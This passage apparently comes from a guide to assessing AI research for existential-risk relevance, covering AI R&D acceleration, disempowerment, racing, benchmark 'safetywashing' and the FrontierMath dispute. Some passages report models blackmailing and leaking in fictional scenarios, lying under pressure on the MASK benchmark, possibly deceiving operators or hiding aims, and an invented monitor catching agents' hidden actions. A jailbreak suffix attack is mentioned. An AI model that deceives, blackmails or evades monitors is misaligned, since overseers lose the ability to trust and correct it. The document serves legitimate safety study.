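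To estimate how strong the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research is now, the study measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources used for research have both roughly tripled each year, so the study assumes that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. It also estimates that making algorithms 15% more efficient adds about one point to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, since that is enough to produce the next point.

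The best available figure is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At the time, studies hadn't shown that AI made programmers more productive (METR's own trial found that it slowed them down), but engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

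This conclusion is fragile. The average of 9% is consistent with a recent rise. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total would still be nearly fourfold, and the loop would now be at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the model assumes. If it is, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold should be higher.

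In a METR note (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They study the subject because METR assesses risks from advanced AI and needs to know how capable future systems will be. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a sudden jump would leave less time for safeguards and might give one company or government a large lead over all others. Their estimate doesn't show whether the resulting systems would be safe, but it could change how much time people think they have to make them safe.

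### How developers use measures of acceleration

This kind of research is directly useful to AI companies because some of their safety policies refer to the acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The faster pace has to last long enough to produce two years' progress in one, so a brief burst of good results wouldn't meet the threshold.

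Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If staff account for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, doubling the staff's productivity raises total effort by only about a quarter. A survey in which engineers say they work twice as fast is therefore weak evidence that a company has crossed the threshold.

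In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. On 10 November it told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the document released a day earlier with Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that this particular model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

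METR had just published its own assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. If the causes are additive, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR's comparison period differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so the doubling alone doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold.

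A doubling in the pace of research also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's threshold is about how fast progress is, while the economists' condition is about whether it will keep speeding up by itself. AI could double the pace of research and then run into a shortage of chips. A self-sustaining loop could also begin while progress was still slow, and a company that watched only the speed of progress would notice the loop late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has admitted it did not always spot significant accelerations promptly and may miss them again.

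The measurements affect decisions at Anthropic. Before the company's policy was rewritten in February 2026, crossing its threshold for automated AI research required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company is now considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. Anthropic could therefore use a more accurate measure of acceleration, but an economist would struggle to develop one from public data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. When METR examined Anthropic's claims in February, the company supplied unpublished results from its internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

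### Whether people lose influence as their work matters less

People might also lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and share them. People have some direct influence through voting and buying things, but much of their remaining influence comes from being needed.

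As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of this work, companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in others. For example, a company that makes most of its money from AI might lobby for laws that suit AI, while AI-generated media make those laws more popular. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could permanently disempower humanity. They propose a mechanism to investigate but don't estimate how likely it is, because their method is conceptual and relies on examples from history and present institutions.

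Kulveit and colleagues ask what would keep a government respecting people's votes and property rights once it no longer needed most of its citizens. One objection is that people don't need jobs to have power. Pensioners rarely work, yet politicians pay close attention to them, and people who owned shares in AI companies could live well on the profits. But this influence and income would last only as long as the government respected pensioners' votes and shareholders' property rights. Oil states are a rough guide to how such a government might behave, since they can raise money without taxing many people, though political scientists disagree about how much this weakens democracy.

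Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn them of the danger and help them organise against it. This would help, but two rival states might both receive an accurate warning and still automate their armies, because each fears what the other will do. The outcome would depend on whether AI also made it easier to reach and enforce agreements.

A more basic doubt is whether humanity as a whole would lose power or a few people would gain it at everyone else's expense. A tiny group that controlled the AI might rule permanently, which would still be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. But the remedies would differ, because preventing a few people from seizing power is a different task from keeping AI systems accountable to people in general.

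History also gives some reason for optimism, because many countries extended the vote and built welfare states during the two centuries in which machines have replaced human labour. Displaced workers found other work that employers needed, though, so this is little comfort if AI eventually does nearly everything. The argument that people lose influence when they are no longer needed therefore depends on very extensive automation, and a modest fall in one kind of job is weak evidence for it. A study of whether governments became less responsive to citizens when they stopped needing their taxes or military service would be more useful, because it would test that argument directly.

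### How much safety is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied the trade-off between the benefits of AI and the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), his simplest model supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk each year that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use it. It should stop when

v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. At first, v(c) is about 6. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises. With these numbers, they should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

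How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. One common assumption in economics, logarithmic utility, is that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The formula then becomes

years of use = 1/δ − v₀/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40

where v₀ is the starting value of 6. Over those 40 years consumption grows about 55-fold, and humanity has a one-in-three chance of going extinct. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, which is also a common assumption, society should stop after only four and a half years, with about a 4% chance of extinction. So two economists who agree completely about the danger of AI could still recommend very different policies. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years of life don't lose their appeal as quickly as extra consumption does.

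*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of around $10 million that US government agencies often place on preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile.

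That would be worthwhile only if the money actually reduced the risk. The condition for the best amount of spending can be written as:

safety spending / consumption = η × δ × value of life / annual consumption

Here δ is the total risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Suppose a life is worth 180 times a person's annual consumption and the total risk is 1%. If η is 0.01, safety spending should equal 1.8% of consumption. If η is 0.001, it should equal only 0.18%. Economists have good evidence on how people value their own lives but almost none on η, which is close to what funders call tractability. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety can be justified even if we give no weight to future generations. A finance ministry could use that result, but it would need safety researchers to tell it whether the spending would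 reduce the risk.

### Competition and investment

Developers may know that safety is worth a great deal to society and still spend too little on it, because a company that delays a release bears most of the cost itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses game theory to model this problem as a race in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI and each decides how careful to be. Extra care makes a disaster less likely if that team wins, but it also reduces the team's chance of winning.

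In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Each team's best level of safety is then

s = μ / (n × e)

Here s is the chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster, n is the number of teams, and μ is how much ability varies between them. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds losing. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a 50% chance of safety, and five teams each choose 20%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, so openness doesn't always help.

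Investment can add to the pressure to release models. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes the AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates within individual companies and can speed up progress even when AI has little effect on the wider economy. A company that spends an extra month on safety testing then loses a month of sales and some of the computing power those sales would have paid for. AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so the pressure to release depends largely on what investors expect. According to UA.News, Anthropic warns in its filings that using AI in research could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to develop and test safeguards.

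The racing model shows how competition could make developers less careful, but it doesn't test whether this has happened. An economist could compare how long companies test their systems just before and just after a rival's major release. If companies spent much less time on testing after the release, regulators would have a stronger case for minimum testing periods that apply to every company.

### A careful study with a weaker link

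*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August, is probably the best-known recent study of AI and jobs. It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for many American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms observed continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, then compares employment across those groups and between ages.

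They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

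Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Base pay changed little. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is what you would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and other explanations remain possible. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation cuts the estimated difference between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. This may be because, for example, the pandemic damaged graduates' education or AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Relative employment in the most exposed jobs had also started to fall before ChatGPT, after a boom during the pandemic. About 13 points of the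 later fall cancelled out that boom, and another 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey and 13 in the payroll data.

The study counts against the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment. It also makes rising interest rates an unlikely main explanation, because accounting for them hardly changes the estimate. It is much less useful for deciding between views of existential risk.

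| View of the danger | What the young-workers study adds | A more informative measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is about to speed itself up | Almost nothing, because a few thousand AI researchers could double their pace without changing national payrolls | The extra research that each gain in AI capability makes possible |
| People will lose influence as their work matters less | A little, because firms are hiring fewer beginners where AI replaces tasks, though experienced workers have not suffered | Workers' share of national income, and how governments treat citizens they no longer need |
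| AI systems will pursue aims that nobody intended | Nothing, because an obedient system and a deceptive one could do the same bookkeeping | Tests for deception and hidden aims |
| Competition will lead developers to neglect safety | A little, because replacing workers is a market worth racing for | Length of safety testing before and after a rival's release |

### Would the result differ if the danger were low?

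A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to any empirical study by imagining two worlds. In one the danger is high and in the other it is low. If the study would probably have come out the same in both, its result should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. This follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of high danger after the result = odds before × P(result if danger is high) / P(result if danger is low)

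Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is high. She might think a 19% gap for young workers had a 50% chance of appearing if the danger is high and a 45% chance if it is low. Learning of the gap should then raise her estimate from 10% to about 11%. If economists instead found that AI research had become self-sustaining, she might think this result had a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is high but only a 20% chance if it is low. Her estimate should then rise from 10% to 25%. These probabilities are invented, and another funder might choose different ones.

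A reviewer has to specify which danger is meant. "High risk from AI" could mean that systems will deceive their operators, that one company will gain enormous power, or that people will slowly become unnecessary. A study of junior hiring has some bearing on the third danger but none on the first. A reviewer who skips this step can easily mistake any evidence that AI is powerful for evidence that it is dangerous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest that AI is good enough to replace some beginners, but people who think the risk is tiny generally accept that too.

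Most people who expect gradual disempowerment would not have predicted mass unemployment by June 2026, so its absence is only weak evidence against their view. The same payroll data could become more informative later. If the gap spread to workers in their forties and workers' share of national income fell sharply, the idea that AI complements experienced people would be much less plausible.

A study can fail this test and still be relevant to existential risk, because the test is meant for studies presented as evidence of how dangerous AI is. Jones's models take the danger as an input, so their results can't be used to estimate how large it is, but they could change how much a government spends. Similarly, a trial showing that a certain kind of inspection works would be useful even if everyone already agreed about the danger.

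### Politics and institutions

Labour-market research may still matter indirectly. Voters who ignore warnings about superintelligence may care a great deal about whether their children can find work, and their anger could change what governments do about AI. Local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. AI's growth depends on computing power, so campaigns over jobs could slow it too.

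It is hard to say whether this would make a catastrophe less likely. A government worried about unemployment might require safety tests before companies release more capable systems. It might instead tax AI to pay for retraining, which would do nothing about loss of control. Or it might subsidise its own AI companies to protect jobs from foreign rivals, and so make a race worse.

Better information about jobs could also help institutions cope with rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues think that moving workers between jobs probably costs more when technology changes faster, and that laws and democratic procedures may fall behind. A government dealing with a sudden employment crisis would have less attention for a dangerous AI system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish indicators that officials can track, which might give a labour ministry enough warning to prepare support before people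 lose their jobs. That would make the country more resilient, though the effect would probably be small compared with that of a good safety test at an AI company.

The fall in junior hiring might affect safety more directly. People who can check AI systems' work in law, medicine or software usually learned by doing the simpler work that AI now does. If companies stop hiring beginners, there may be too few experienced people in fifteen years to notice when a system's work is wrong or deceptive. The payroll data don't show whether this expertise is being lost, because young people may be learning the same skills elsewhere. A study that followed them for several years and tested how well they could find errors in AI systems' work would be much more relevant to existential risk than another estimate of how many found jobs.

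## Checking whether a paper could raise the risk

A paper can be relevant to existential risk because it would make a catastrophe more likely, though its authors rarely intend this. A safety method might make AI systems more capable in general, or a study of a weakness might teach attackers how to use it. A test that makes a dangerous system look safe could persuade a company to release it, and a forecast could convince rival developers that they have to hurry. An assessor should subtract these harms from the benefit expected through the paper's path to impact.

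### Measuring safety and capabilities together

A capabilities externality is an increase in AI systems' general abilities as a side effect of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't treat such increases as always bad, since a more capable system can avoid more accidents. But it can also do more damage if it has the wrong aims or someone misuses it, so the effect on total risk is unclear. They suggest that researchers measure and report a method's effects on both a safety metric and general capabilities.

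Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike the training data. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats should flag a photograph of a lorry instead of labelling it a dog with high confidence. They plotted how well image classifiers detected anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better.

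Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy normally comes with half a point of anomaly detection. If a new method adds four points of accuracy and two of detection, it does improve detection, but any method that made classifiers four points more accurate would have done the same. A method that adds two points of detection without changing accuracy makes classifiers safer than they would have become anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot shows that such methods are possible.

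The comparison is only as good as the measure of capabilities. For example, ImageNet accuracy would not reflect a method that halved the cost of training or made a system just reliable enough to sell.

Researchers can avoid some of the problem by choosing a narrower goal. Making a system more knowledgeable can make it more truthful, whereas honesty only requires it to say what it believes. Hendrycks prefers honesty as a goal for this reason, though he warns that lie detection might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and help developers draw out new abilities. Making systems averse to gaining power doesn't improve their abilities by default. It restricts what they can do, so companies and armies may not want it.

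### How closely safety scores follow capabilities

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much popular safety benchmarks measure general ability. They use the title to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. They blame companies that want to look responsible, applicants who want grants, and a habit of counting anything by well-known safety researchers as safety work.

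They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score. To do this, they put the models' results on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, on a common scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varies most from model to model. This combination was the capabilities score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

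For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capabilities. The Spearman correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

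| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Overseeing systems that outperform people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
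| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

A higher score means safer behaviour in every row, so the last two correlations mean that more capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge useful for making weapons. Scores on around half of the benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capabilities.

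A paper's scoring rule can matter as much as its subject. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always assigns its answer a 90% probability, and the other is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a measure of calibration error gives each a zero. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probabilities and what happens, gives them 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though the two are equally well calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

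Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety research, but that conclusion goes well beyond their data. Their two alignment benchmarks measure which answers people like, and people like clever answers. The correlations show that these benchmarks are poor tests of alignment, but give little evidence about whether a capable system might hide its aims.

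Later studies support the general warning but cast doubt on the individual figures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, which is meant to measure bias. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

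Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between capability and scores on benchmarks for AI agents could depend on what was scored and which models were tested. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model whether records of agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. Models' scores on both kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but their scores on recognising safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. More capable models also seemed more prone to blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40.

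Some of the same researchers have tried to build a benchmark that separates the two properties. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for instance by having it write a press statement. They count the answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%) while honesty fell (−59.9%). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief can't be counted as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

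### What a high correlation leaves open

A benchmark whose scores correlate closely with model capabilities can still measure something that matters for existential risk. If larger models become better at refusing to help terrorists, the world is safer in that respect even without special safety research. The correlation does weaken the case for prioritizing such research, since developers will probably make the improvement anyway. Even then, a method that achieves it two years earlier could be valuable if the danger would otherwise arrive first.

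The correlation also comes from comparing different models, while a paper usually changes one. A team might improve TruthfulQA scores by training a model to admit ignorance, without adding to its knowledge. The 81.2% figure doesn't rule this out, but it is a reason to ask for the capabilities results as well.

Scores on some benchmarks should rise as models become more capable. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is useful as a warning when models gain that ability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the *Safetywashing* team, calls such tests "diagnostic" and says that the *Safetywashing* analysis concerned benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores.

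In the post, the team also accepts that correlations change. TruthfulQA scores were less correlated with capabilities among weaker models, and the team thought sycophancy scores might follow the same pattern. A high correlation could also mean that the test doesn't measure the property in the situations where it matters. For example, a model might answer every quiz question truthfully and still deceive its operators when it had something to gain.

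A low correlation proves even less, because a test that gave models random scores would have one too. A commenter on the post added that correlation doesn't show how much the score changes. If the best and worst models differ by only half a point, no company will advertise the improvement, even if the score correlates closely with capabilities.

### Hazardous information and false reassurance

Hazardous information is true information that makes it easier to cause harm. Jailbreak research routinely produces it. One well-known attack finds a string of characters that can be added to many different harmful requests to make a model comply. Developers need to know about the attack to defend against it, but anyone who reads the paper can try it.

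The net effect of publishing depends on whether defenders can act first. If researchers warn a company about a weakness in its model before they publish, the company can change the model within weeks, and the paper can often make its point without working code. A recipe for a more dangerous virus is different, because people can't be protected against it that quickly. The harm also depends on how much the paper adds to what is already available. Repeating what is in a textbook adds little, but a paper that collects scattered facts into one usable procedure may add a lot.

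False reassurance is harder to spot because the paper looks like ordinary safety work. On R-Judge, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets a headline score of 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, even though it can't tell safe from unsafe. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models on it, the one that scored safest was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also among the weakest at graduate-level science questions. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence, and a more capable version would lose that protection.

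Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Only 34% list the risks they leave out. A pass rate can also mislead about how often harm will occur, because it doesn't account for how common each kind of request is. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. But hateful requests are nearly three times as common in real conversations, so by Yu and colleagues' formula the model would give about six times as many unsafe answers to hateful requests as to requests about self-harm. This adjustment is of limited help for existential risk, since a single answer to a very rare request could lead to catastrophe.

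In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort that could give them false confidence, but accepted that such confidence could become a problem. Large developers now publish safety results with each major model, so an assessor should take the objection more seriously.

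### Benchmarks and forecasts as fuel for a race

A paper that only measures or forecasts AI progress can still raise the risk. Developers can train on a benchmark's problems, or use the scores to choose between training methods without training on the problems. A hard, well-made benchmark is therefore useful to developers who want to improve the abilities it measures.

Forecasts can also raise or lower the risk, depending on how people respond to them. If economists showed that AI research was about to accelerate by itself, a government might prepare inspections, but a company might conclude that whoever reaches that point first will stay ahead, and cut its safety testing. A forecast of slow progress could also do harm if it led officials to delay preparations they turned out to need.

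The value-of-information formula doesn't account for the possibility that a paper raises the risk. It considers a single funder, who can't expect to lose from free information if they use it sensibly, because they can always ignore it. But information can leave rivals worse off, because each also reacts to what the others have learnt. For example, a public ranking shows developers each other's abilities, and this knowledge raised the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, although regulators can also use the ranking to decide whom to inspect.

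An assessor should therefore find out who will have the results and when. A study of how close AI is to building pathogens could go to governments and developers some months before everyone else. Early release to a limited group is much less useful for a study meant to change public opinion.

### The disputes over Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2%. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

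A contractor for Epoch AI, known as Meemi, made the complaint public in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and the post claimed that they had not known of OpenAI's involvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. AiNews reported that Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six of them had told her they would have reconsidered taking part. Meemi's objection was partly about honesty, but also about capabilities. People who thought they were helping the public track AI might have been helping OpenAI improve it, and they should have been able to choose whether to do that.

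Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions", except for a set held back to check OpenAI's results (Fortune, 2025). He also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but this agreement was only verbal. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It also said that OpenAI had commissioned more, even harder problems.

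A held-back set of problems addresses the charge that o3's score might be inflated, but not the charge about capabilities, because OpenAI could still use the other problems to compare versions of its models. It's unclear how much that helped, but the counterfactual effect was probably modest, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself. Public measures such as Epoch's index of capabilities also have a benefit, because they let researchers study how fast AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they estimated the strength of the feedback loop in AI research.

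The argument returned in April 2025, when Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn office work, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. Critics saw this as confirmation that research on AI trends contributes to capabilities work. Donors worried about AI had helped fund the founders' expertise and reputations, which the founders were now using to speed up the AI development those donors feared.

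The founders believe that automation would make people vastly richer, and they worry much less than their critics about AI taking over, so in their view the company does no harm that needs excusing. Epoch AI also remained a separate organisation, and their departure didn't change the accuracy of its published work. Someone assessing a single paper can therefore ignore what its authors did next, but a funder deciding whether to support an organisation for several years has to consider it, because the grant partly pays to train people who may go on to work anywhere.

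### Whether safety researchers may advance capabilities

The best argument for allowing safety research that also advances capabilities is that some dangers appear only in capable systems. For example, nobody could study hidden reasoning in models before models could reason. A rule against such research would also favour methods that companies are reluctant to adopt, such as adversarial training.

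Hendrycks and Mazeika object that capabilities research is "obviously not neglected". Other people will build the more capable systems, and safety researchers can study those. Far fewer hours go into safety research, and every hour that safety researchers spend on capabilities reduces that number. They also doubt that a well-meaning company should race ahead, since its lead might not last and the money might reduce risk more if spent on safety.

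The other side can use the same fact to argue that one more paper hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive, because thousands of people already work on capabilities. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing a day would then raise it by about 0.003 points. The monitor in the earlier example lowered the probability by 0.006 points, so publishing it would do more good than harm unless it hastened dangerous AI by more than about two days.

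Few papers could speed up AI development enough to raise the risk. A technique that made AI systems far more useful to the public, as training on human feedback did, might have sped it up many times more than that. People who disagree about a particular paper may disagree about how soon someone else would have found the method, or about how much an extra year to prepare would help. If society wouldn't use that year to reduce the risk, a small acceleration does almost no harm.

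### Questions to ask

An assessor can answer some questions about harm by reading the paper closely, but only someone who knows the developers, attackers or officials involved can answer others.

| Possible harm | Look in the paper | Ask someone outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities externality | Did the authors measure general capabilities too, and did safety improve by more than the usual trend? | How soon would somebody else have found the method? |
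| Hazardous information | Are there instructions or code that a reader could use as they stand? | Who knows this already, and can defenders act first? |
| False reassurance | Could a useless or incompetent system score well, and which failures does the test leave out? | Will a company or regulator treat a pass as permission to release? |
| Competition | Do the authors rank developers or predict a large prize for whoever is first? | Would the people in charge respond by hurrying or by taking more care? |

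A paper should disclose who funded it and who has access to its data, but readers may have to look outside the paper for this information. The first version of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI's funding, so it is safest to ask the authors directly who paid for the work and who already has the data.

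## Weighing the limitations a paper states

Authors usually describe some of their study's weaknesses. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. It distinguishes these from a result's effects on society, so a reliable recipe for a dangerous virus could have no limitations in this sense and still be very harmful to publish.

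A reviewer learns little from the number of limitations a paper lists, because a single limitation can invalidate the paper's important conclusion, while a list of eight can leave it unaffected.

### From a limitation to a verdict

The reviewer should first write down the exact claim that matters for the risk, which often differs from the claim in the abstract. Suppose a paper reports that a monitor for AI agents caught 90% of hidden actions in tests on three models. A safety team needs to know whether the monitor will catch most of the dangerous actions that its company's next model tries to hide. A limitation that hardly affects the paper's claim could invalidate the safety team's conclusion.

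The next step is to sort each limitation by what it threatens. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the limitation threatens | What the reviewer needs to know | Example for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect within the study | Could something else have produced the result? | The agents that hid things also had longer instructions, and the monitor may have reacted to the length |
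| External validity | Would the result hold for other people, tasks or settings? | Every test involved writing code |
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture the thing it is said to measure? | The researchers told the agents to hide things, which may look different from an agent hiding its own plans |
| Precision | How far could chance have moved the figure? | The monitor caught 18 hidden actions out of 20, so its true rate could be as low as 70% |
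| Age of the models | Would newer systems give a different result? | The newest model in the tests came out 18 months ago |

The age of the models is a question of external validity. It should have its own row because AI systems change within months, much faster than human beings or laboratory equipment usually do.

The reviewer then asks which way each limitation biases the result, and by how much. Some limitations make a claim stronger. If the test agents were unusually good at hiding things, the monitor's 90% score probably underestimates how well it would do against ordinary agents. If nobody can tell the direction of the bias, the limitation widens the range of plausible results on both sides.

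To judge whether a limitation is large enough to matter, it helps to work out how wrong the result would have to be to change someone's decision. If a safety team would install any monitor that catches at least 60% of hidden actions, a limitation doesn't matter much if it means the true catch rate might be ten percentage points lower than reported, but it does if the rate might be fifty points lower. Several small limitations can also add up to a large one if they all bias the result in the same direction.

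A claim survives if it stays true across the whole plausible range. It weakens if the reviewer has to narrow it or assign it a lower probability. It fails if the study no longer gives any real reason to believe it, though the claim may still be true.

Authors don't list every limitation, so the reviewer should also look for ones they left out. The methods section is the best place to start, especially the parts on who took part, what the researchers prevented them from doing, and which plans changed during the study.

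### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work that someone making biological weapons would also have to do. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

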